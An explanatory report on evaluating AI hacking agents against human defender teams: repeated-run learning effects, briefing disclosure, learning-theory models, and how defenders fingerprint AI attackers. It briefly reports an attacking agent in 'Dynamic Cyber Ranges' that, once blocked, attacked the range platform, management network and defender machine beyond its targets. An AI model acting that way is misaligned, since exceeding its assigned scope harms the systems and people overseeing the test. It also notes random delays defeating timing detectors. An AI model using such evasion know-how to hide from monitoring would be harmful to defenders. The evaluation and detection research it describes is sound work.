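# Learning effects and blinding when human defenders face repeated AI attack runs

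## What live trials measure and how repetition and knowledge can bias them

In a live trial of AI hacking ability, an AI agent attacks a computer network while people defend it. The aim is to find out how much harm the agent could do to a real organisation. The score depends on both the agent and the defenders, who remember what they saw in earlier runs and act on what the organisers told them about their opponent.

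The attacker in such a test is an agent, which consists of a language model and a harness. The harness is software that gives the model instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the output, repeating this until the model reaches its goal or uses up its budget. The agent attacks a cyber range, a simulated network that people can break into without hurting anyone. A team of people, called the defender team or blue team, monitors that network and responds to the attack. A run is one complete attempt by one attacker against one defended network.

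Ranges vary a good deal in size. In The Last Ones, a range that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test AI models, the attacker has to steal data from a protected database inside a simulated company. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides that attack into 32 steps and 9 milestones. The agent uses Kali Linux, an operating system that includes a large set of hacking tools. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of the range, estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete the whole attack.

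AISI started with simpler "capture the flag" puzzles, in which attackers prove they got in by finding a hidden string of text. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved on because the puzzles were unrealistic, had limited complexity, and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

### One run, from briefing to score

Before a run, the organisers brief both sides. They give the agent a goal, such as a file to steal, and a starting point, which may be outside the network or on a machine inside it. They give the defenders a description of their network and a list of what they may and may not do. They may also tell the defenders something about the attacker's type, which can be a human, an AI agent, or a human working with an AI agent. Whatever they tell defenders about the type is the disclosure, whether or not it is true.

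Once timing starts, the agent scans for machines, tries the services it finds and looks for passwords that give it access to the next computer. Much of this leaves traces in the logs. Monitoring tools turn some of these traces into alerts, which reach the defenders among many false alarms. If an analyst picks out the right alert and takes the affected machine off the network, the agent has to find another route.

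The defenders usually have other work to do while under attack. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (qweary, 2026) gives an attacker's account of the March 2026 regional finals of the Western Regional Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US college contest. Nine defender teams, eight of students and one of AI agents, spent two days under attack from professional and student hackers, some of whom also directed AI agents. Some volunteers gave the defenders business tasks throughout, while others ran the scoring and logistics.

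A run ends when the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time or budget. Scorers can count the milestones the agent reached, measure how long the defenders took to first respond, or estimate the damage. In the college competition, teams earned points for keeping services up and completing tasks, and lost points for successful attacks. After the first day, the head scorer asked the attackers to submit only findings that were new or especially damaging, so a simple count of findings would understate what the attackers did on the second day.

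The Russian security company Positive Technologies used another scheme at its Standoff exercise in October 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* that defender teams spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents. The organisers marked the teams on whether they reconstructed the attack correctly and on the harm to a virtual business.

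After scoring a run, the organisers can restore every machine from a saved copy and restart the agent with an empty memory, but they cannot erase what the defenders remember.

### Why the tests need human defenders

Leaving out human defenders would avoid that difficulty, and most published range results do leave them out, but the best models now beat undefended ranges every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the clearest case. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it and did not deliberately include a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

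Interpreting the count also requires knowing the test conditions. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, notes that AISI tested the models without the OpenAI cyber safeguards that apply in public use, so the results do not reflect performance with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the other limits. The range had automated security controls, but no security team watched it or responded. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, so they effectively began with a foothold, though without login credentials.

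AISI therefore does not claim that the model could avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage on a live network. It also calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may well be able to do more than this range required.

Success rate alone also can't distinguish two of the three models, because both scored 100%. They still differ in speed and cost. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Adding a team of defenders would make the test harder and would also test evasion, which a range without defenders hardly tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6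 Sol's 51%.

An exercise with human attackers shows how much defenders can matter. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent its red team, its in-house attackers, against two critical infrastructure organisations at the same time and with the same playbook. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and took the affected machines offline in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded. Yet the attackers took over the whole Windows domain and reached the most sensitive systems in both organisations, so a score that counted only goals reached would have been the same for both. The networks differed as well as the teams, so the gap in response cannot be attributed to the people alone, but it is far too large to ignore when assessing what an attacker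 could do to a working organisation.

Software defenders can partly substitute for human ones. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) runs each scenario on the same infrastructure, first without a defender and then with an AI one, to measure the defender's effect. Researchers can restart an AI defender from an identical state before every run, which makes the runs easier to compare. But this tests the attacking agent only against software, and at most organisations people are still involved in responding to an intrusion.

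### Why the same defenders come back

One run is weak evidence of an agent's ability, because the same agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails on the same range. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10. If two models each had a 45% chance of success per attempt, they would differ by at least three successes in about a quarter of such 10-attempt comparisons. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

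Testers want many runs, which are easy to arrange without defenders. Constantin notes that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy over four days in November. Twelve runs of median length would total about 185 hours, so some of them must have overlapped. A defender team cannot properly defend several copies of a network at once. Covering those 185 hours one run at a time would take about 23 eight-hour shifts, each as long as the Standoff exercise.

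Organisers could instead use a new team for every run, but they would then need twelve skilled teams for each agent they test. The college regional final, which drew the best university teams in its region, had eight. Organisers who cannot find enough teams will ask the same ones to return.

The confidence figures above depend on runs being independent and the chance of success staying the same. Both conditions may fail if one team faces all twelve runs. A weak team makes every run easier for the agent, and a team that improves makes the later runs harder. Twelve runs against one team therefore provide much less information about defenders in general than twelve runs against twelve teams, even though the two trials could have the same fraction of successful runs.

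### The fourth run and the briefing sheet

In a hypothetical trial, a team of five defenders faces the same AI agent four times in two weeks, each time on a restored copy of the same network. In the first run, the agent reaches the payroll database in six hours, and the second and third runs go much the same way. During the third run, an analyst notices that the agent lists every user account in an unusual order a few minutes after taking over a machine. In the fourth, she watches for that behavior and cuts the machine off within nine minutes. The agent's record is three successes and one failure, even though its model and harness are the same in all four runs.

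The defender spotted a signature, a recurring trace by which defenders can recognise an attacker. Using it is attacker-specific learning, which is improvement that helps only against an attacker already met. By the fourth run she has also learned where the payroll database sits and which alerts mean nothing, and that knowledge would help her against any attacker. Her score combines both kinds of learning. They need to be separated because an organisation that this agent attacks for the first time may know its own network well but not the agent's habits. The agent's results there will be closer to its first-encounter performance, meaning how it does against defenders who have never met it. Most of the evidence on how quickly people learn an opponent's habits comes from laboratory games, and little comes from live exercises.

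Now suppose a second team has never met the agent, but its briefing sheet has an extra line telling it to expect an AI. The team leader assumes the attack will be fast. She sets accounts to lock after three quick failed logins, plants fake password files for the intruder to find, and moves two people from reading reports of suspicious e-mail to watching automated alerts. The lockouts may stop the agent in the first hour if it guesses passwords at high speed, but if it comes in slowly through a phishing e-mail, the two people who might have caught it are now watching alerts. Either way, the extra line changes the agent's score, and nobody can tell from the briefing alone whether that score is too high or too low.

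At the college final, a live competition with the roles reversed, the human attackers knew that one defender team consisted of AI agents. One attacker, qweary, had studied the weaknesses of such teams and planted a decoy account on that team's machines, hoping that its removal would give the AI a false sense of security. The AI team finished fifth of nine, but we can't tell from the ranking how much this targeting hurt it, and the description of the targeting comes from a single participant. An earlier experiment may have been biased in the AI's favor. Anthropic says that its model Claude came 10th of 28 teams in the same kind of competition, where the attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams.

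### Four quantities behind one score

A score therefore has a clear meaning only if the trial specifies whether the defenders have met this attacker before and whether the organisers told them that it is an AI. Combining these two conditions gives four quantities that a trial might estimate. The percentages below are invented and represent the share of runs in which the same agent reaches its goal.

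| Defenders | Not told that the attacker is an AI | Told that the attacker is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| New to this attacker | 60%: a first attack on an organisation with no warning | 48%: a first attack after a warning about AI attackers |
| Experienced with this attacker | 32%: repeated attacks by an agent that nobody has identified as an AI | 24%: repeated attacks by an agent that defenders know to be an AI |

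Suppose a trial puts one team through four runs after telling it to expect an AI. The agent has a 48% chance of success in the first run and, if the team learns all it can from that run, a 24% chance in each of the other three. The average success rate measured in such a trial would be 30%, which matches none of the four cells and is half the rate an unwarned organisation would face.

The combined effect of experience and disclosure may also differ from the sum of their separate effects. In these numbers, experience cuts the agent's success by 28 points among defenders who were not briefed and by 24 among those who were. A gap like this could arise because experienced defenders have already guessed what they are facing and so learn less from the briefing.

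The right cell depends on the decision. A government that wants to know what a newly released agent could do to unprepared firms needs the top left cell. To learn whether a public warning would help, it needs the difference between the two cells in the top row. A bank that drills its staff against a known agent needs the bottom right cell. Organisers can vary the order in which teams meet attackers, or keep the attacker type from them, but they have to first choose which quantity to measure. A success rate is of little use to readers if the report omits how often the defenders had met the agent and what their briefing said, because the rate could then belong to any cell or to a blend of several.

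The table's four cells are a simplification. Defenders who have met an agent once are in a different position from those who have met it ten times, and a briefing can do more than name the attacker type or leave it out. At Standoff, as Antipov describes it, the defenders knew that autonomous AI agents were taking part but had to work out for themselves which attacks came from agents and which came from people. That situation fits neither column of the table.

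## How defenders learn an attacker they meet again

Defenders who face repeated runs learn the agent's habits and their own network, and they also get general practice. They become faster with their monitoring tools and better at dividing up the work, which would help them on any network and against any attacker. Knowledge of the network is useful only on that network, and knowledge of the agent's habits stops helping when the attacker changes.

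### Changing the attacker or the network

When the same team repeatedly defends the same network against the same agent, all three kinds of learning improve its results together. No analysis of the scores can separate them, so the organisers have to change something between runs. Suppose a team needs 100 minutes to contain an agent in its first run. The table gives invented figures for its fifth run, depending on what the organisers changed after the fourth.

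| Fifth run | Minutes to contain the attack | Learning that can still help |
|---|---|---|
| New attacker, new network | 80 | General practice |
| New attacker, same network | 55 | General practice and knowledge of the network |
| Same attacker, new network | 60 | General practice and attacker-specific learning |
| Same attacker, same network | 15 | All three |

General practice saves this team 20 minutes, the difference between its first run and a fifth run in which everything is new. Knowing the network saves another 25. Knowing the attacker saves a further 40 minutes on the old network, but only 20 on a new one. The extra 20 minutes come from knowing how this attacker behaves on this network, for example that the agent always reaches the payroll server through the same staff computer. The defenders lose those 20 minutes if either the attacker or the network changes.

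The second row comes closest to how defenders at a working organisation would perform when they first meet the agent. A trial that reported only the bottom row would make the agent look much easier to contain than it would be at such an organisation.

Each team has only one fifth run, so organisers would need several teams to test four versions of it and would have to compare averages. The new attacker must also be about as strong as the old one, since a stronger attacker would make it look as if the defenders had forgotten what they learned. Organisers can account for differences in strength by having different teams face the attackers in different orders.

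### From remembered attacks to a decision

Instance-based learning theory describes how people use past experience to make repeated decisions, in enough detail to calculate what a defender would do. *SpeedyIBL* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2021) sets out the current version. An instance is a memory of a situation, the action the person took, and the outcome. When a similar situation comes up, the person recalls some of these instances, uses them to estimate how well each available action would turn out, and picks the one with the best estimate.

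Some memories come to mind more easily than others. The theory represents this with a number called activation. For a memory *i* at time *t*, it is

$$A_i = \ln\left(\sum_{t'} (t-t')^{-d}\right) + \alpha S_i + \text{noise}$$

Here *t′* is each earlier time the person had that experience, and *d* is the rate at which memories fade. Each occurrence adds a term to the sum, so frequent experiences are easier to recall. Older occurrences add smaller terms, so recent ones count for more. *S* measures how closely the remembered situation matches the present one, and *α* is the weight given to that match. The noise varies randomly between people and moments.

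Activation then determines the probability of recalling each memory:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{A_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{A_j/\tau}}$$

A small *τ* means that the most active memory nearly always wins, while a large one gives the others more of a chance. To value an action, the theory multiplies each remembered outcome *x* by its probability of recall and adds up the results:

$$V = \sum_i P_i x_i$$

This is the blended value, and the person takes the action with the highest blended value. If they have no relevant memories of an action, the estimate comes from a rule of thumb instead.

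In a hypothetical exercise, a defender learns that an intruder controls a staff computer. She can take the file server offline for the day and always lose 6 points for the lost work, or leave it online and lose 10 points if the intruder steals the files but none if the intruder goes elsewhere. In runs 1 to 3, she faces other attackers, none of whom touch the file server. In runs 4 to 6, she faces a new agent and leaves the server online, and all three times the agent goes straight to the files.

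If we simplify the arithmetic by setting *d* to 0.5 and *τ* to 1, ignoring the noise, and treating the situations as identical, the probability of recalling an outcome is its share of the summed terms. Before run 7, the thefts are three, two and one runs old, which gives 1/√3 + 1/√2 + 1/√1 = 2.28. The harmless outcomes are six, five and four runs old, which gives 1/√6 + 1/√5 + 1/√4 = 1.36. She has had three of each, but the thefts are more recent, so she recalls a theft with probability 2.28/3.64, or 63%. The blended value of leaving the server online is −6.3, which is worse than −6, so she takes it offline.

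After one or two thefts, she would still have preferred to keep the server running. The value of leaving it online was −3.6 after the first theft and −5.3 after the second.

A long break between runs can change her decision. If the organisers wait for the length of 20 runs before run 7, all six memories are old, and the thefts lose most of the advantage of being recent. The blended value rises back to −5.2, and she leaves the server online again. If the organisers instead skip the break and bring in an attacker that doesn't target the file server, she loses 6 points protecting it unnecessarily. This effect of the earlier attacker on her performance against the later one is called carryover, and here it makes her defence worse.

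### A direct attacker and a wandering one

*Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games* (Prebot, Du and Gonzalez, 2023) reports an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University that tested whether people improve more against some attackers than others. The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to defend a simulated manufacturing company with seven machines in three groups. The attacker started among the staff computers and tried to reach the operational server. Players lost points for every machine on which it gained administrator access.

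At each step, a player could monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, remove an intruder from it or restore it. The game then showed how many points the player had lost on that step. After two short practice games, everyone played seven games of 25 steps, each starting from the same state. The researchers randomly assigned each player to one of two scripted attackers for all seven. "Beeline" started with information about the network and went directly to the operational server. "Meander" started with none and tried to take over every machine in one group before moving to the next.

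Beeline did more damage, as the researchers had predicted. The table shows averages per game. A disruption begins when the attacker hits the operational server and ends when the player recovers it.

| Average per game | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Steps to recover the server | 2.75 | 1.31 |
| Points a passive player would lose | 160 | 100 |

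Players' losses fell over the seven games against Beeline (p < .001), but the change against Meander was too small to distinguish from chance (p = .29). Disruptions also fell against Beeline (p < .001), but not reliably against Meander (p = .07). Prebot and colleagues tested the difference between the two trends directly and found an interaction for both losses (p = .005) and disruptions (p < .001). Recovery time showed no reliable trend, so players seem to have improved by stopping the attacker before it reached the server rather than by repairing the damage faster.

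The players' actions fit this account. The researchers classed an action as proactive if it blocked the attacker's next move, and reactive if it repaired a machine the attacker had already compromised. Over the seven games, the proactive share rose and the reactive share fell. The rise was clear against Beeline but uncertain against Meander. Players who took more proactive actions lost far fewer points.

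The interaction matters because both groups practiced the same amount on the same network. If general practice or knowledge of the network had produced most of the improvement, the Meander group should have improved too. Something about the attacker caused the difference between the groups, though the effect was small. The number of games played accounted for about 2% of the variation in losses against Beeline and 8% of the variation in disruptions. Most of the rest came from differences between players.

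Prebot and colleagues think predictability explains this. Both attackers followed fixed rules, but Beeline took a more direct route through fewer machines, so players could more easily predict where it would go next and get there first. Instance-based learning would give the same result, because an attacker that keeps creating the same situation strengthens the same few memories, while one that wanders spreads a player's experience over many situations.

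The paper also offers another explanation: Beeline left more room for improvement. Players started out much worse against it, and after seven games they had only caught up with the Meander group. The game's scoring scale may add to this effect. On average, each group lost 35% of what a passive player would lose against the same attacker. If each group had cut its losses by a fifth, that would be about 11 points against Beeline and 7 against Meander, so a test on raw points could find a difference in learning even if the proportional improvement was equal.

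The Meander group still had room to improve, since it was losing 35 out of a possible 100 points, though even a perfect player might not have avoided all of that loss. Seven games may also have been too few. In *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*, Du, Prebot and Gonzalez (2024) had simulated defenders built on instance-based learning play 2,000 games each of the same task. The simulated defenders learned against both attackers and improved more against Beeline, as in the human data. This match makes it more plausible that people improved through instance-based learning, but it doesn't show why Beeline was easier to learn, because both explanations predict the same pattern.

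A better test would keep the possible damage equal and vary only the route. One group would face an attacker that always took the same path, and the other would face an attacker that chose at random among several equally short paths. If the first group still improved more, predictability would be the likely reason.

### Attackers that randomise or learn

*Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) used a much simpler game and varied the attacker's strategy for 927 Mechanical Turk workers. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker either hacked or did nothing, and the defender either watched the network or did nothing. Players saw only neutral labels, such as "opponent" and "option A", and started with 200 points.

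Each player defended against one of three programmed attackers. The "random" attacker hacked half the time. The "minimax" attacker also chose at random but hacked in only 2 rounds out of 15 on average, a rate that gives the player the same expected result whatever they do. The "adaptive" attacker recorded the player's past choices, predicted their next one, and chose the best reply.

| Attacker | Average final points | Best expected final points |
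|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 250 |
| Adaptive | 132 | 395.5 |
| Minimax | 67 | 66.7 |

Players scored the most points against the random attacker. As a share of the maximum possible score against each attacker, they did best against minimax, where they earned all of it, and worst against the adaptive attacker, where they earned a third. The minimax result can't show whether players learned, because learning could not have changed it. Likewise, in any trial where the defenders' choices hardly affect the outcome, flat scores would not show that the defenders had learned nothing.

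The random attacker is more informative for studying agents whose behaviour varies. Nobody could predict its next move, but the best reply was simply to watch the network every round, which players did 82% of the time. So defenders can learn to exploit an attacker's habits even when they cannot predict its individual moves. The adaptive attacker followed a strict rule, which made it in principle the most exploitable of the three, but players would have had to work out how it was using their own choices, and few came close.

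Uncertainty about payoffs made the adaptive attacker even harder to play against. Watching the network did not always stop a hack. Players finished with an average of 163 points against the adaptive attacker when the game showed the outcome of a hack under surveillance as a fixed number of points, but only 107 when it showed an unknown chance of winning or losing. The same change made no significant difference against the other two attackers. Defenders in a live trial rarely know how much harm an intrusion will do, so they are closer to the uncertain version.

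*A Cyber-War Between Bots* (Du, Prebot and colleagues, 2023) compared two attackers in simulation. One learned from its own experience through instance-based learning, and the other was an efficient attacker that followed fixed rules. The learning attacker could be the more difficult opponent, even though the researchers had carefully designed the rule-based one for the task. This suggests that a learning attacker might also be harder for people to defend against, but the experiment included no human defenders.

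In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 Mechanical Turk workers with jobs in software or IT services each played 40 rounds against a learning attacker on a network of six cloud machines. In every round, the player chose one machine to protect and the attacker chose one to attack. The attacker was a deep Q-network, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward.

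Players clearly tended to repeat a choice that had just worked. After a successful defence, they chose the same machine again in 36% of cases in one version of the game and 27% in the other. After a failure, they did so in only 13% and 8% of cases, compared with the 17% expected from random choice. A strong influence of recent experience would produce this pattern, but so would a simple habit of repeating successes and abandoning failures, which requires no understanding of the attacker. Aref and colleagues say they cannot separate the possible explanations with their data.

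The experiment is a poor measure of how fast people learned the attacker's behavior, because the attacker was changing too. It acted at random about 66% of the time in the first ten rounds and 8% of the time in the last ten. A player whose results stayed level might have been improving as fast as the attacker. The scoring also made changes hard to see, because the attacker could take at most one machine per round and everyone's score stayed near the top of the scale.

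In one of the game's two versions, players also saw forecasts of the attack's likely path, calculated partly from the attacker's own strategy. They protected 85.9% of the data by value, against 85.3% for players without forecasts, a difference well within chance. With 40 players in each version, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Players also chose which version to join by accepting one of two job listings posted on the same morning, so the groups may have differed from the start. The forecasts didn't bring a large benefit here, but they could still be useful.

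### From online players to professional teams

These experiments show that people can improve against a repeated attacker within an hour, and that the attacker's behaviour affects how much they improve. They are weak evidence of how many runs a professional team would need. In the Beeline and Meander game, only 12 of the 120 players had more than five years of security experience and an advanced degree in the field. Players with a stronger security background did slightly worse. Prebot and colleagues observed that these players spent more of their moves analysing machines, which does nothing to stop the attacker. Careful analysis would probably be more useful on a real network, where it can reveal how the intruder got in, so professionals might learn faster or slower than the online players.

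Feedback also differs. The players found out after every move how many points they had lost by it, while a professional who isolates a computer may not learn for hours, or ever, whether an intruder was using it. In the theory's terms, the outcome part of the memory is missing, or it arrives late and the defender has to work out which of many earlier decisions caused it. Organisers can supply the missing outcomes by holding a detailed debrief after each run, with a timeline of everything the agent did, and this should speed up attacker-specific learning. Two trials with identical agents and equally good defenders could then produce different scores because only one of them held debriefs.

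Longer runs, by contrast, could make learning easier. A game in the Beeline experiment had 25 moves, while an agent attacking a large range may work for many hours and take hundreds of actions. If the agent repeats a habit on each machine it takes over, defenders could learn it within their first run. The later hours of that run would then no longer strictly measure first-encounter performance.

### Agents that never repeat a run exactly

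Beeline followed the same rules in every game, but an agent built on a language model does not. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so two runs with identical instructions soon diverge. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes two customers of an AI security scanner who each rescanned unchanged code and got a different number of findings. To explain this, the paper calculates that if a run involves *L* random decisions, each with a probability of at most *κ* of coming out the same way twice, the probability that two runs match completely is at most *κ* to the power *L*. With 100 decisions and a *κ* of 95%, that maximum is about 0.6%.

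A single move that recurs at the right moment is enough to help a defender, even if the rest of the run changes, and agents seem to be much more regular at the level of single moves than across whole runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks and scored how similar the runs were, with 1 meaning identical. The runs scored 0.87 for using the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for the details the agents gave to those tools. If attacking agents behave the same way, a defender who has learned that the agent lists user accounts right after a break-in will keep that advantage, but one who has blocked a particular command may find that the next run words it differently.

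How regularly an agent behaves also depends on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of agents answering questions. Across repeated runs of the same question, the most consistent model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 2.3 different action sequences, and the least consistent, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 4.2. These tasks are far shorter than a network attack, so the figures for an attacking agent would probably be higher.

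*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same vulnerable machine with the same instructions. Each model's strategy and success varied considerably from run to run, but its timing was steady, with the first successful exploit typically coming after about 30 seconds. The models also differed in their habits. Qwen took login details from one service and tried them on another in 57% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini did so in 49%, while the Claude and Gemini models never did.

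A team that had practised against the Qwen agent might learn to change all shared passwords at the first sign of a break-in. That would help in somewhat more than half of its later runs against the same agent, but would waste time against the other two. All four models made their first exploit at a similar speed, so preparing for that speed would help against any of them, and some of the learning that looks specific to one agent may apply to a whole family of attackers. Part of this similarity could come from the harness, which was the same for all four models. A team that learned patterns that come from the harness might keep its advantage when the organisers replace the model, but lose it when they update the harness, even if the model stays the same.

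The file server example illustrates how variation slows learning. Suppose the agent leaves the server alone in the second of its three runs and steals the files in the other two. The blended value of leaving the server online before the next run is then −4.3 instead of −6.3, so the defender keeps it running and the agent may succeed again. Defenders can still learn when attacks vary, though. The similarity term in the activation formula allows a defender to draw on memories of attacks that were similar but not identical to the present one, and the players who faced the random attacker found a good reply even though its moves had no pattern from round to round.

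Defenders may also see much more of an agent's early behaviour than of its late behaviour. Antipov reports that in a September 2026 trial by the Standoff 365 platform and the training company CyberED, only 33 of 310 agents completed a full practice attack. If agents often stop halfway, defenders see the opening in every run but see how the agent behaves near its target in only a few. They could become very good at handling the first stage while having little practice with the last, and an occasional successful run would expose that weakness.

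### No learning curves from professional exercises

Measuring how the same professional team does against the same attacker over repeated runs would be the obvious way to settle these questions. No one appears to have published such a learning curve for either human or AI attackers. Professional exercises usually have a different purpose and bring a team together only once.

Cyber Czech, an exercise at Masaryk University in Brno in March 2019, is a typical case. *Traffic and log data captured during a cyber defense exercise* describes how 20 people from Czech public bodies and critical infrastructure formed five teams and defended a simulated network for two days. The attackers were security professionals who knew the network well and had planted some of its weaknesses. The exercise was meant to let participants experience incidents in a safe place and practice preventing further attacks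 and reporting to management.

Even hour-by-hour scores from such an event would be hard to interpret as learning. A security hole that defenders close on the first day stays closed on the second, so the attackers' job gets harder even if the defenders have learned nothing about them. Human attackers also notice what no longer works and try something else. Measuring a learning curve requires restoring the network before each run and using an attacker that starts from the same state each time. These conditions are easier to meet with an AI agent than with a human team.

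The Standoff exercises involve AI attackers but have not provided a learning curve either. Antipov reports the results of the October 2026 event as a ranking of the teams and some special awards. For the larger Standoff 17 that summer, the report gives totals of 245 critical events caused by 23 attacking teams and 551 incidents detected by the defenders. These totals cannot show whether a team handled its fifth attack by an agent better than its first.

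Organisers who already run repeated trials could fill much of this gap with little extra work by publishing each team's result for every run, in order, along with the dates, the attacker's model and harness, and the debrief findings. A final run with an unfamiliar attacker on the same network would then give a first estimate of how much of the defenders' improvement was specific to the agent they had faced before.

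## The traces that make an AI attacker recognisable

Defenders can learn an agent's habits only from the requests it sends, the commands it runs on machines it has taken over, and any text it leaves behind, because they never see its instructions or reasoning. A trace in these records may be common to AI agents in general, or specific to one language model or one harness. If all AI agents leave the same trace, defenders can use it to work out that the attacker is an AI, even when the organisers have withheld this. If only one model leaves it, it mostly helps a team that has faced that model before. A trace from the harness can remain after the model is changed.

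| Layer | What defenders might see | What it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Pace and timing | Bursts of commands with uneven pauses between them | Automation; with enough data, one pairing of model and harness |
| Choice and order of commands | The same tools in the same order, run after run | Sometimes one model, but also anyone with the same tools |
| Written text | The wording of forms, scripts and comments, or a model's name | AI in general, and one model if there is enough text |
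| Reactions to errors | An instant switch to another method, or thousands of repeated attempts | Automation, and possibly one model |
| Harness habits | Slow requests that always end after the same number of seconds | One harness or a small group of them |

### Pace and timing

LimaCharlie, a security company, describes AI agents as faster than a person but slower than a script, with irregular pauses while the model works out its next step. This is a practitioner's impression, and timing doesn't always distinguish an AI agent from a human attacker. Ten commands in two seconds rule out a person typing by hand, but a human attacker running a prepared script can produce the same burst. Pauses are also ambiguous, because people stop to read the output.

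The best measurements come from agents that browse the web, which are not attackers. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, all through the same harness, while a script on each page recorded their clicks, scrolling and typing. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) then tried to identify the model behind sessions it had not seen before. Its F1 score was 0.75, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would give about 0.07. F1 falls both when the classifier misses a model's sessions and when it attributes another model's sessions to that model.

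The classifier relied mostly on timing, especially how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. Inserting random delays sharply lowered the classifier's score. A classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of the loss and relied more on what the agents clicked and typed.

Recognition also required many recorded events. The score was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An attack on a large range can take hundreds of actions, so a single run might give a classifier enough data, but a quick break-in would not.

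### Choice and order of commands

*Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026) identifies the model behind a hacking agent from the commands the agent types on a decoy machine. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Trace* assigned 98% of sessions to the right model family, choosing among seven models.

The test was easy in several respects. Each family had only one model in it, so *Trace* never had to tell two versions of the same model apart. All the sessions came from one puzzle-like scenario, and the test sessions were run under the same conditions as the training sessions. The classifier may therefore have partly learned how each model solves that particular puzzle, and its accuracy could be a good deal lower on a different network. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a drop of this kind among browsing agents. Their classifier scored 75 to 79 out of 100 on one type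 of Wikipedia question, but only 41 to 50 when it had trained on another type.

Defenders might also notice choices that a skilled person would not make. *AEGIS* (2026) compares attacking agents with expert human testers at the points where the agents got stuck. One agent dismissed possible attacks because a version number looked wrong, but a tester would usually have tried them anyway. Agents also tended to commit early to a narrow line of attack and deal with problems only after they occurred. These differences are hard to use in a live incident because a defender would have to notice what the attacker did not try. The researchers also looked only at failures and relied on their own judgement of what an expert would do. Inexperienced humans might also make these mistakes, and stronger models might avoid them.

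Some attackers are people working with an agent, and their traces can change partway through a run. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of human penetration testers with and without AI help, found that attack paths tended to repeat under the same model configuration until a person redirected them. Two participants who worked without AI reached the internal networks by exploiting a gateway between them. None of the participants with AI got in that way, and the AI tried it for only one of them, who had told it to. Defenders who have learned the agent's usual route could therefore recognise it for hours and then miss a move that the human chose.

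### Reactions to errors

An agent that meets an obstacle often tries something else almost immediately. Sophos, another security company, recorded a harmless AI agent trying to download the Python programming language from its official website. Security software blocked the download, and the agent tried a slightly different command one second later. About ten minutes and several more failures later, it took three seconds to switch to another Windows tool.

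Sophos points out that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. Now ordinary AI agents do it too, so on a network where staff use them, the trace will cause false alarms. A range with no legitimate agents would make the trace look more reliable than it would be at a real company.

A blocked agent may also attack systems beyond its assigned targets. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, an attacking agent that could not reach its targets went after the platform hosting the range, the management network and the AI defender's machine. Defenders or referees in a live trial would probably notice this quickly. But *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that agents need the same explicit limits as human testers, so an attack on the range itself may indicate that the attacker was badly briefed rather than that it is an AI.

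An agent's errors may also reveal which model it runs on. *AgentTrace* (2026) tests this with Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, including large and small versions of the same model, all on the same harness. Pasquini and colleagues describe the method as instructing the agent to copy ambiguous strings into a tool, then studying how it repairs the resulting failures. Defenders can't use this method directly because they don't give the attacker its instructions.

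### Written text and the names agents give

Pasquini and colleagues study a problem much closer to the one the defenders face. Their defender sees only the requests that arrive and the commands that run on its machines, and cannot question the model. They call this position "blind and passive", a term unrelated to blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing the attacker's type. The defender can, however, choose which services the attacker will find.

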